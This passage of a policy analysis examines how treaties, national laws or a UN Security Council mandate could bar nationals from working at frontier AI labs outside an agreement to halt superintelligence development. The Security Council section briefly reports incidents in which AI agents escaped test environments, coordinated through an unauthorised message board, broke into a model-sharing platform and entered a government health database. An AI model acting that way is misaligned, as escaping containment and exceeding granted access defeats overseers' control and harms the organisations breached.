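The illustrative clause therefore combines a computing limit with a list of labs. The committee would apply the limit when deciding whether to list a lab, using intelligence about chips and electricity, and the employee would only have to check the list. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent.

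### What work counts

The clause covers technical work under any arrangement, since a lab could otherwise avoid it by turning its employees into consultants. It leaves out cooks, accountants and receptionists, whom laws against membership of a terrorist group have never handled well.

The duty would cover only work done for the lab, so it would not reach a professor who publishes a paper that the lab reads, or a volunteer who fixes a bug in free software that the lab uses. MIRI's draft is broader, because it tells parties not to assist prohibited research by "teaching" or "publishing". That might be workable as a rule for governments, but as a crime it would threaten much of the profession. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, and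 any lab can read those papers.

### What the person must know

Resolution 2178 requires a terrorist purpose, which is often hard to prove but does separate fighters from tourists. A similar requirement would not work for AI, because hardly anyone takes a job at a lab in order to cause a catastrophe. An engineer helping to build superintelligence could honestly say she thought it would cure diseases.

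Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". That might suit a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence in defiance of everyone else, but it would not help against ordinary staff, who would deny, usually sincerely, that their work comes at humanity's expense.

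The clause therefore requires only that the person knew the lab was on the list. Recruiters could try to keep the person from finding out. Taiwan's investigators suspected this of firms that hid their Chinese ownership. Many legal systems treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, and an AI law would need that rule.

### Who should be exempt

MIRI's draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or weaken verification. It does not exempt safety research by name, but safety work that does neither is lawful. A listed lab could call almost any team a safety team, so a licence should depend on the tasks in the contract, and the researcher should have to report any change in them.

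The draft is more generous to whistleblowers. Article X would protect people who report violations in good faith, and relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Employers could not dismiss them, governments could not prosecute or imprison them in retaliation, and non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting. Parties would also offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point to a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other experts.

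A whistleblower at a listed lab has usually worked there, which would be an offence under the clause. Article X bans criminal action in retaliation for the report, but it probably doesn't excuse the earlier work. Without immunity, an engineer who became alarmed after a year would have a good reason to stay abroad and keep quiet. The clause therefore gives immunity to people who come forward before an investigation into them begins. A few will use it cynically, but the information is probably worth more than the lost convictions.

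Junior staff are a harder case, because exempting them would let a lab train a new generation of experts from abroad, and "junior" has no settled meaning. It would be simpler to cover them but set lower penalties, perhaps a fine for a first offence.

People who had joined before the listing would have six months to leave. Britain allows one month for leaving a designated area, but that would be too short for an engineer, who may have a lease and children at school. The period could be shorter for senior researchers if the lab was close to a dangerous training run.

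### What MIRI's draft says about people abroad

Paragraph 3 of Article VIII requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". Paragraph 4 bars parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing such research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later described these obligations as making it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to enable banned research "anywhere", but paragraph 4 contains neither phrase and addresses the parties, which are states.

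The later reading therefore depends on whether "jurisdiction" includes active nationality jurisdiction, a state's power to regulate what its nationals do abroad. A lawyer could argue that it does. But treaties that require states to use this power usually do so explicitly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and MIRI's draft has no equivalent provision on nationals.

Article IX requires penalties that deter "domestic researchers", which could mean a country's citizens or the people who work in that country.

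The commentary on paragraph 4 partly supports the later post. It explains that each state should remain responsible when research is split between countries, as when a company in one country hires an employee in another who remotely operates chips in a third. But this example assigns responsibility by location, so the country where the employee is located must act, whatever the employee's nationality. If the employee moves to a state outside the agreement, the commentary does not require the home country to act.

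The draft clearly requires a party to stop people in its own territory from helping a foreign lab. It allows a party to punish citizens who do so abroad but does not clearly require it, so the post describes a stronger rule than the treaty contains. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention's sentence on nationals would make that punishment a clear requirement.

The draft does let states interview people who have worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment. *Article IX*, an online version of the article from If Anyone Builds It, would also have states monitor researchers' whereabouts. A government could then learn that an expert had left for a prohibited lab and still have no law under which to charge them.

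### Three cases

Suppose country A has joined the AI agreement but country B, which has a listed lab, has not. The table compares three rules: the 2014 wording with AI work in place of terrorism, the illustrative clause, and MIRI's draft as written.

| Person | Adapted 2014 wording | Illustrative clause | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen of A who moves to B to join the lab | Covered | Covered | Unclear once in B |
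| A citizen of B who has worked in A and goes home to join the lab | Missed | Missed once in B | Missed once in B |
| Someone in A who works for the lab remotely | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| A citizen of A who becomes a citizen of B only and then joins the lab in B | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The citizen of A who moves to B to join the lab is the person most like a foreign terrorist fighter, and the adapted 2014 wording works well for her. The offence is complete when she sets out, so the police can arrest her at the airport. The wording would work less well for her brother, who moved to B years ago to design websites and now takes a job at the lab, because he has not travelled for a prohibited purpose. The illustrative clause applies to work rather than travel, so it covers him.

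The returning citizen of B is the largest problem. The 2014 wording does not cover him because he is going to his own country, just as it does not cover a Syrian refugee who goes back to Syria to fight. Country A would also find it hard to stop him at the border, because Article 12(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people from being arbitrarily prevented from entering their own country.

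The illustrative clause has the same gap. It applies only to work for an enterprise "in another State", so it doesn't cover B's citizens who work at B's own lab. Removing those words would require B to prosecute them, which would amount to ordering B to close the lab. If the Council could get B to accept such an order, it would have little need for a rule about staff.

This gap matters because many of the best researchers work outside the country where they studied. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace classified more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors by where they took their first degree. Fifty-seven percent had studied in China, and 69 percent of those now worked there, so people with Chinese degrees who worked elsewhere made up about 18 percent of the sample. People with American degrees were 13 percent of the sample, and 89 percent of them had stayed, so those who worked elsewhere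 made up 1.4 percent.

These figures show where researchers studied, not their citizenship, and some of the people with Chinese degrees are now American citizens. Even so, researchers who could go home to China appear to far outnumber Americans living abroad. If China joined the agreement, as MIRI's plan requires, Chinese law would apply to those who returned. Otherwise, the adapted 2014 wording would not cover most of the likely moves.

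DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, shows how much such returns can contribute. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, 2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers who wrote the lab's seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and they were the most cited group. Most of those eighty are now in China. How long they had spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed.

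A rule about movement would not affect the larger group who never left China. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Hoover could establish, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A country that can train its own experts relies less on experts coming from abroad than MIRI's argument suggests.

The remote worker would break the illustrative clause by working from home in A, but the adapted 2014 wording would not apply because she has not travelled. MIRI's draft is also clearest on this case. Evidence would be easier to get than in a case abroad because the police could search her home and computer, although the lab might pay her through another company, which could make her link to it harder to prove.

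A person can escape all three rules by changing nationality early enough, since Country A has jurisdiction over his work only while he is its citizen or on its territory. But naturalisation usually takes years, and the clause would cover any work he did for the lab in the meantime. Country B could shorten the wait by granting experts citizenship sooner. Country A could then try to claim jurisdiction over recent ex-citizens, but other governments would probably see that as excessive.

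### Finding the staff

AI staff are much easier to trace than foreign fighters. Hoover identified DeepSeek's contributors from the names on seven DeepSeek papers, including a team of 31 who appeared on all seven. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reconstructed moves between companies from the jobs that people list online. An investigator could use both methods without the host government's help.

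These records would be most useful before a ban, for identifying who has the relevant skills. Once a ban was in place, a listed lab could leave names off its papers, and its staff could delete their profiles. Some labs already publish so little that Scher and colleagues could not count the technical contributors at Anthropic or xAI. Even for DeepSeek, Hoover could not establish the affiliations of 85 of the 356 authors.

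Silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. An expert who stops attending conferences and answering old colleagues' emails might attract similar attention, although that would not be enough to convict anybody.

To convict, a prosecutor would have to show that the person did technical work for the lab after the six months ended. A signed paper might prove this. Otherwise the best evidence would be inside the lab, where the host government would protect it, and the only witness might be a former colleague who had accepted immunity.

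### Arresting them

Extradition from the host country is very unlikely. A request would usually fail the dual criminality test, because B would not have outlawed work at its own lab. Many countries, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens at all. A host may also give a foreigner asylum. In 2013 the United States charged Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, with leaking secrets. Russia gave him asylum and later made him a citizen.

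The main risk for an engineer would come from travelling anywhere else. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted her on fraud charges connected with sanctions on Iran. Canada did not have the same sanctions, so the case was largely about whether her alleged conduct would also have been a crime there. In 2020 a judge ruled that it would have been.

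If the Security Council required every state to create the same offence, a lack of dual criminality would rarely prevent extradition from a third country. An agreement among a few states would not have that effect.

Arresting a valuable engineer could still provoke retaliation. China detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested Meng and released them only when she went home almost three years later. A small country might choose not to arrest an engineer on the wanted list who was changing planes there.

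Fighters who survived often came home because their side had lost, yet British courts convicted few of those who had left. An engineer at a successful lab might never need to return, so convictions could be even rarer. But she would have to give up visits to her parents, holidays in most countries and foreign conferences. That would deter some people more than the prison sentence.

She might also have more to lose at home. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is nearly $600,000 per employee for six months, or more if the company had fewer staff earlier in the year, as it probably did. Staff who earn that much often own houses and shares that a government could freeze.

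This advantage may be smaller than it looks. AI companies often pay partly in shares, and a treaty that halted frontier AI would make those shares worth much less. An engineer who expected a criminal charge could also sell her house before leaving. Seizing assets would work best against people who left suddenly or whose families still depended on those assets.

### How many people would still go

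MIRI's estimate of 5,000 technical staff is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in six model papers or announcements, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They raised this to 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists.

They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's impression, and another might have named different people.

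A simple estimate of the number of staff who would join a non-party lab despite the offence is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c* × *d*), where *N* is the number of staff, *p* is the share who would join such a lab if it were legal, *c* is the share of those people whom the law covers, and *d* is the share of covered people whom it deters.

If all 5,000 people work in countries that join the agreement and 5 percent of them would go abroad without the law, that is 250 people. If 40 percent of those 250 would be returning to their own country, where the clause cannot apply, and the law deters half of the others, it would stop 75 people and 175 would still go. The table varies the last two assumptions.

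| Share covered | Share of covered people deterred | People who still go |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 175 |
| 60% | 80% | 130 |
| 90% | 50% | 138 |
| 90% | 80% | 70 |

These percentages are guesses and don't come from data. The quick response to the US-persons rule suggests that deterrence could well be stronger than it was for fighters. But coverage limits the law's effect whatever the true figures are. If the law covers only 60 percent of those who want to go, the other 40 percent can still leave, even if it deters everyone it covers.

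The 175 would be about as many people as the Kimi K2 paper credits, but most would be ordinary staff. If the critical group has 300 members and they behave like everyone else, 15 would want to go and about 10 would still go.

Ten people could be enough if the host country had plenty of chips. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people behind frontier AI as a small, dense network who carry knowledge between organisations when they move. It traces nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which had drawn heavily on Google Brain. Anthropic was founded by a small group who had left OpenAI.

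These numbers are a reason to concentrate on the critical few. It would be far easier for governments to offer 300 people generous jobs and interview them regularly than to police everyone with relevant skills. But governments would first have to identify those people correctly, and the list would change every year.

The total of 5,000 is probably too low by now. Anthropic alone has more employees than that, although many of them do no research. Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If a treaty took effect years from now, more of those people would have worked on large models, and a listed lab would have a bigger pool to recruit from.

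### Whether people would go where the offers are

Researchers' current movement gives only a rough idea of what would happen under a ban. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 34 percent of the researchers in its sample worked in the United States and 41 percent in China. A coalition of the two countries would start with three-quarters of these researchers. In 2022 the United States had 46 percent and China 27 percent, so their combined share has barely changed even though China has overtaken the United States.

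Money alone has not drawn many Americans to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has spent two years courting foreign scientists with a new visa and large research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Yet for every researcher with an American degree who worked in China, 30 with Chinese degrees worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

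That suggests that a non-party country would struggle to attract foreigners with no connection to it. It would probably have more success with its own citizens, whom the law would not cover. The comparison is limited, though, because researchers in the United States can currently do frontier work there, and under the agreement they could not. A person who has turned down a Chinese salary for years might reconsider if the alternative were changing careers.

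### When AI systems do the research

A staff rule restrains a lab only as far as the lab needs people, and that need is changing quickly. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from zero in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. People and Claude worked together on about 90 percent of the research, a measure that includes large pieces of work under close human direction.

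About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company by then, nearly six for every employee across all roles. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Code is a poor measure of scientific progress, but the increase does mean that a lab can attempt much more with the same staff.

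Automation weakens the case for a duty covering ordinary engineers. If AI systems can take over a quarter of the work, a lab that once needed 200 people might manage with 150, and the 175 who still left in the first example would be more than enough. The next quarter may be harder to automate, because people tend to hand over the easiest tasks first.

But the few people who decide what the AI agents should try become more important, because an expert who can direct hundreds of agents takes more capability abroad than the same person did in 2024. The offence would then matter for fewer people, but each one who escaped it would do more damage.

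The listed lab would still need a capable model and chips to run it on. It could train the model itself, download one or rent access from a company abroad. Scher and colleagues did not restrict most existing AI services because, as of August 2025, those systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is out of date, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude was doing a year later. Their commentary mentions the possibility of barring non-parties from renting chips or using the coalition's models. Such a ban now looks at least as important as one on staff. An AI agent has no nationality, so no version of paragraph 6(a) would apply to it.

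## Whether the Security Council would adopt and enforce such a duty

A rule like the illustrative clause would bind every country only if the Security Council ordered it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council would first have to find that frontier AI development is a threat to the peace. The Charter probably allows that finding, but the Council has discussed AI since 2023 without making it. The veto is a bigger obstacle, because the most advanced labs are in the United States and China, and either country could block the resolution.

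### The Council's record on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of a "catastrophic and existential" threat and backed a UN agency for AI, perhaps modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The permanent members' reaction was muted, according to The Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*. The United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

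In October 2024 all fifteen Council members agreed to a presidential statement, which requires consensus. In it, they promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the statement as the Council's first text specifically about technology and peace. Negotiators apparently removed most of the practical parts, such as a passage on expert advice. They also dropped a reference to anticipating the effects of new science. Requiring states to prosecute engineers would go much further than this statement.

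The disagreements were more open at the September 2025 debate, which South Korea's president chaired. Guterres asked governments for coherent global rules (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Russia questioned whether AI as a broad subject fell within the Council's mandate.

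Morocco came closest to proposing a legislative resolution. It suggested that the Council consider a measure like Resolution 1540, the 2004 order on weapons of mass destruction, for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. If "non-state actor" kept its 2004 meaning, the rule would not cover a lab that works with its government's permission.

On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. They promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Security Council's work, but the statement takes no position on AI governance, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Only four of the Council's fifteen members supported the statement, and Slovenia's term ended the same day.

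The Council returned to the subject three times in September 2026. On the 2nd it held an informal dialogue about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On the 11th it met to mark 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington and was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks among members over the statement's wording on new technology, even though terrorism is the subject on which they have legislated most.

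At the briefing on frontier AI on the 23rd, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which brings it within the Council's remit. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, Xinhua reported. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but that is much less than agreeing to a binding order.

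### Whether frontier AI is a threat to the peace

*Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper from the Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps between AI and the Council's way of working. One is that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The paper is mostly about AI in conflicts, such as automated targeting and cyberattacks. An Article 39 finding would be harder to justify for a lab that trains a very capable model but has not yet harmed anyone.

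Supporters of finding a threat to the peace can point out that the Charter does not limit such threats to particular technologies. Security Council Report describes findings under Article 39 as fundamentally political, which gives the Council considerable latitude. The Council has already used that latitude to treat Ebola, and weapons that terrorists might one day obtain, as threats.

They can also cite recent incidents. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in detail. On the day of the September briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who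 co-chairs the panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). If he is right, Pakistan's 2004 objection that a merely possible danger did not justify legislation would not apply.

The Council could also find that an uninspected lab threatens the peace without accepting that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Governments that do believe this might bomb a foreign data centre rather than let a training run finish, so the lab could cause a war even if its models were harmless. A problem with this argument is that a coalition could create the threat to the peace by making threats itself, and then ask the Council to act against the lab.

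The COVID-19 pandemic shows that the size of a danger does little to determine how the Security Council responds. By July 2020 the virus had killed about half a million people, far more than the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Yet the Council's resolution described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker finding than it had made about Ebola. The United States and China had spent months arguing over whether the resolution should mention the World Health Organization.

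Opponents of a finding would add that experts disagree about the danger and that AI has enormous peaceful uses. Brazil warned in 2023 that concentrating discussion of AI in the Council would treat it too much as a security matter. States have also barely begun to define the problem. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many international talks on AI and security in 2025 were still about agreeing terms and identifying concerns.

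A more serious difficulty is that companies based in permanent member states are doing the same work. If frontier AI development is itself a threat to the peace, then OpenAI and DeepSeek are both threats. The United States would veto any finding aimed at OpenAI, an American company whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

A drafter could avoid this by calling the threat "the development of AI above agreed limits and outside international inspection". Resolution 1540 similarly condemned the spread of nuclear weapons without condemning the five permanent members' arsenals. Pakistan complained about that double standard. Members of an AI agreement could answer such a complaint better than the nuclear powers could, because they would have stopped their own dangerous training runs first.

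The Council could therefore make the finding lawfully, or at least no court would be likely to stop it. Members would be more likely to vote for it after a cross-border accident that nobody could blame on a permanent member, but by then the finding might come too late to be useful.

### Who would veto it

In 2014 no permanent member wanted to protect ISIL. A frontier lab outside an AI agreement, however, may be a lawful company that its government is proud of, and that government may have a veto or an ally that has one.

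| Who is in the AI agreement | Where the lab is | Likely result in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | A state that no permanent member protects | A resolution could pass |
| United States and China | Russia, or a close ally of a permanent member | Veto likely, unless the ally has become a nuisance |
| China but not the United States | United States | American veto |
| United States but not China | China | Chinese veto |
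| Neither | Either country | Veto by whichever country hosts the lab |

If both countries joined, each would have good reason to sponsor a resolution, since neither would want a third country to overtake it while its own labs stood idle. Russia could still veto the resolution. It co-sponsored Resolution 1540, so it doesn't always object to legislation by the Council. But it currently wants national control of AI, and it might ask for an unrelated concession, such as sanctions relief, in return for its vote. France and Britain have labs too, including Mistral in Paris and Google DeepMind in London, so both would probably need to join the agreement or at least accept its limits.

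A resolution would also need votes from at least four elected members. They might be more willing to vote for it if they thought the duty would fall mainly on engineers from other countries.

An alliance with a permanent member does not always protect a state from Security Council sanctions. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, yet it voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons between 2006 and 2017. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed the next round, although the other thirteen members voted for it. North Korea's conduct had not improved, but relations among the permanent members had become much worse. Those relations could worsen again after an AI agreement.

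If the United States or China had a leading lab and stayed outside the agreement, it would veto a resolution imposing this duty. Leaving its name out of the text would not help, because the target would be obvious if only one country had labs above the limit. The members of the agreement would then have to rely on their own laws.

A Council mandate is therefore hardest to obtain where it would be most useful. The two countries employ three-quarters of the AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample. If both joined the agreement, a treaty clause would already cover those researchers while they remained there, and a Council mandate could extend coverage to at most the remaining quarter. If China stayed out, the Council could do nothing about the lab that China's researchers might join.

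In September, the US and China agreed to hold talks that the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both countries could therefore join an agreement, but neither has proposed doing so.

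If both did join and one later left, a resolution adopted before then would stay in force, because the country that stayed could veto a repeal. But any of the Council's fifteen members, including the elected ones, could block the listing of the departing country's labs if the committee in charge decided by consensus, as committees that run UN sanctions lists normally do.

Since 2011, a name has come off the al-Qaida list 60 days after the ombudsperson recommends removing it, unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. The drafters could give an AI committee a similar rule for adding labs, so that any lab that inspectors found to be over the limit would be listed unless every committee member objected.

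A procedure as automatic as this could get an order past a permanent member's veto, but it couldn't make that member obey. The Council tried one when it lifted sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. It let any state in the nuclear deal bring the sanctions back, and no veto could stop that. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China called the restored sanctions invalid and refused to recognise them.

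### Why not order the host to close the lab?

A duty on states to bar their nationals from working at a foreign AI lab can seem redundant, because a Council with the votes to bind the host state could order that state to close the lab. If the Council lacks those votes, it presumably also lacks the votes to impose the duty, which has the same purpose.

The objection assumes that the host state would obey the Council. North Korea has carried out five nuclear tests since the Council ordered it to stop in 2006. The same resolution also required other states to withhold technical help, so the Council did not have to choose between the two measures. A lab could also defy its own government, or the government could close the lab publicly and move the work to a military site. In either case, other countries could still bar their nationals from helping.

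How much this would hurt the lab depends on where its staff come from. A small, rich country that had bought chips and was recruiting abroad could lose most of its lab's staff. China would lose far less, because it trains many of its own researchers. A country defying the Council would also be a natural target for a chip ban, which other states can enforce at factories and ports. With such a ban in place, the staff duty would mostly stop experts from helping the host country get more out of the chips it already had.

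The second half of the objection is stronger. A government that would veto an order to close a lab would know that a ban on joining the lab serves the same purpose. Still, a permanent member with ties to the host country might veto the order but abstain on the ban, because the ban requires nothing from the host and the member could tell the host that the lab remained lawful. India could accept Resolution 1540 for a similar reason, because the resolution did not restrict its arsenal.

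The Council could more easily adopt a general staff duty before any lab existed outside the agreement, because no host country would yet have jobs and investments to defend. But the duty would also seem least urgent then, and the Council has legislated mostly after crises.

### Four routes to a similar rule

Other ways to create the duty bind fewer states or cover less conduct than a general mandate would, but some need much less agreement.

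| Route | Who is bound | Whose consent it needs | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Chapter VII mandate | All UN members | Nine Council members, with no veto | Weeks or months to adopt, then years for national laws |
| UN sanctions on a listed lab | All UN members, in dealings with that lab | The same votes, then usually all fifteen members for later names | Days after a crisis, if the votes exist |
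| Treaty clause on members' nationals | Members of the agreement | Every state that joins | Usually years |
| Matching national laws | People within each country's jurisdiction | Each government or parliament | Days to years |

The general mandate would cover the most countries, including those that never joined the agreement. But like Resolution 2178, it would depend on each state to write the offence into its own law.

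Sanctions on a lab would fit Article 41 of the Charter more easily, since the article already mentions cutting economic relations. The Council can also act quickly against a single target. In 2006, it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test. Slovenia suggested in 2024 that the Council consider adding cybercriminals to sanctions lists, so the Council has already heard a proposal to use these lists against threats from computers.

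If a lab's assets were frozen, foreign banks would refuse its money and cloud companies would close its accounts. It is less clear that a freeze would stop an engineer from working there, because such measures usually forbid giving a listed body "funds" or "economic resources", and a person's labour may not count as either. The resolution should therefore ban technical services explicitly, as the North Korea resolution did.

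The Council could also put individuals on a sanctions list, as it did in 2007 when it froze the assets of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Listing would work better for the few hundred people who matter most to frontier AI than for thousands of ordinary staff. But it would raise the problems that arose in *Kadi* and *Nada*, and a listed researcher would have more reason to stay under the host's protection.

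A treaty clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the Council. It binds only states that have agreed to it, which answers the objection that India and Cuba raised in 2004, and no state outside the treaty can veto it. But major treaties take a long time. States negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade before signing it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. A country that trains good engineers but never joins would also remain free to send them to the lab.

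Matching national laws can take effect fastest. The American rule on chip factories changed companies' behaviour within days in October 2022. Governments could agree informally on a common list of labs and copy one another's definitions, which would make extradition between them easier. But some parliaments would take much longer than others, and any government could drop its law after an election. Critics could also more easily call the laws protectionist, because the country choosing the forbidden labs might have labs of its own.

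These routes can support one another. States could pass matching laws while they negotiated the treaty, and the treaty could require them to sponsor UN sanctions if an outsider began a prohibited training run. The Council would then vote on sanctions against a particular lab, using a definition that dozens of states had already adopted, which is easier than agreeing on a new theory of threats to the peace. A permanent member could veto sanctions against its own lab, but the other states' laws would still bar their nationals from working there.

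### Monitoring a duty about people

CTED, the UN body that assesses counter-terrorism laws, would be the natural model for monitoring. It can visit a country only with that country's consent, and it is good at finding out whether a government has passed a law. A similar body for AI could check for laws easily enough, but it would find it much harder to learn whether they had kept anyone away from a foreign lab.

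A monitoring body would have to track people, perhaps by asking governments how many licences they had refused and how many known specialists had left. Public profiles and authors' names on papers would provide a rough check at first, but the host state would certainly not let inspectors see a lab's payroll. A state with weak enforcement could therefore look exactly like one whose engineers did not want to leave.

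The Council has little expertise of its own, and *Aware but Unwired* lists the lack of structured access to technical advice among the five gaps it identifies. According to the paper, the permanent members would also be unlikely to agree on a new subsidiary body for AI. Security Council Report recommends an informal expert group, which interested members could set up without a resolution. The group could advise the Council but could not compel anyone to answer its questions.

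A veto can also end a monitoring body that the Security Council created, as Russia's did in 2024 to the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own team. It can publish what its members know, but Russia and China do not accept its authority. The members of an AI agreement should probably set up their own monitoring body from the start and let it report to the Council, so that one veto could not shut it down.

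Punishing a state that failed to stop its engineers would be harder still. The Council does not appear to have imposed sanctions on any state merely for failing to pass the laws that Resolutions 1373, 1540 or 2178 required. It has mostly relied on reports, reminders and technical help. Those methods work on governments that want to comply but lack lawyers or money, but they would do little to change the behaviour of a government that received fees or favours from the lab's host for letting its engineers work there.

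### Legitimising exit bans and driving states away

China already requires some AI specialists at private companies to get permission before they travel. Under a Council mandate, China and other governments could defend such controls as a UN requirement rather than their own policy. Martin Scheinin feared governments would use the resolution on foreign fighters in a similar way.

Some governments might support the mandate for this reason. A country that pays to educate programmers and then loses them to richer employers could use a UN duty to keep them at home. This motive would make it easier to get the votes to adopt the mandate, but it would also make abuse more likely.

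The resolution could let states rely on it to stop someone from leaving only if they have evidence that the person intends to work for a listed lab, and only if the person can appeal to a court. This safeguard would be more useful than a general reminder to respect human rights, because a judge could apply it. China would have an obvious reason to resist it, and could threaten to veto the whole resolution over it.

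The mandate might also discourage some countries from joining the AI agreement. Developing countries repeatedly said at the 2025 debate that they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. In a 2024 debate about cyberattacks, Egypt told the Council that it should not act as a "legislative body" on matters that need wider participation. Both complaints would be stronger if the countries with the best models restricted where other countries' engineers could work.

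India or Nigeria could reasonably ask what it would get in return for barring its nationals from foreign AI labs. A treaty can offer its members benefits, such as access to approved models or a seat on the body that sets the limits. A Security Council order would impose the duty without these benefits, and a government that resented it might enforce it half-heartedly and refuse to discuss joining the treaty.

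A universal duty might, however, encourage states to join the treaty. While only members must restrain their engineers, citizens of countries that stay outside can still take the best-paid jobs. A universal duty would remove that advantage, and a state that had to bear the burden anyway might join for the benefits. This is more likely to work if the treaty already exists and its terms are attractive. If the Council imposed the duty before anyone had negotiated those terms, outsiders would judge the whole project by its least popular part.
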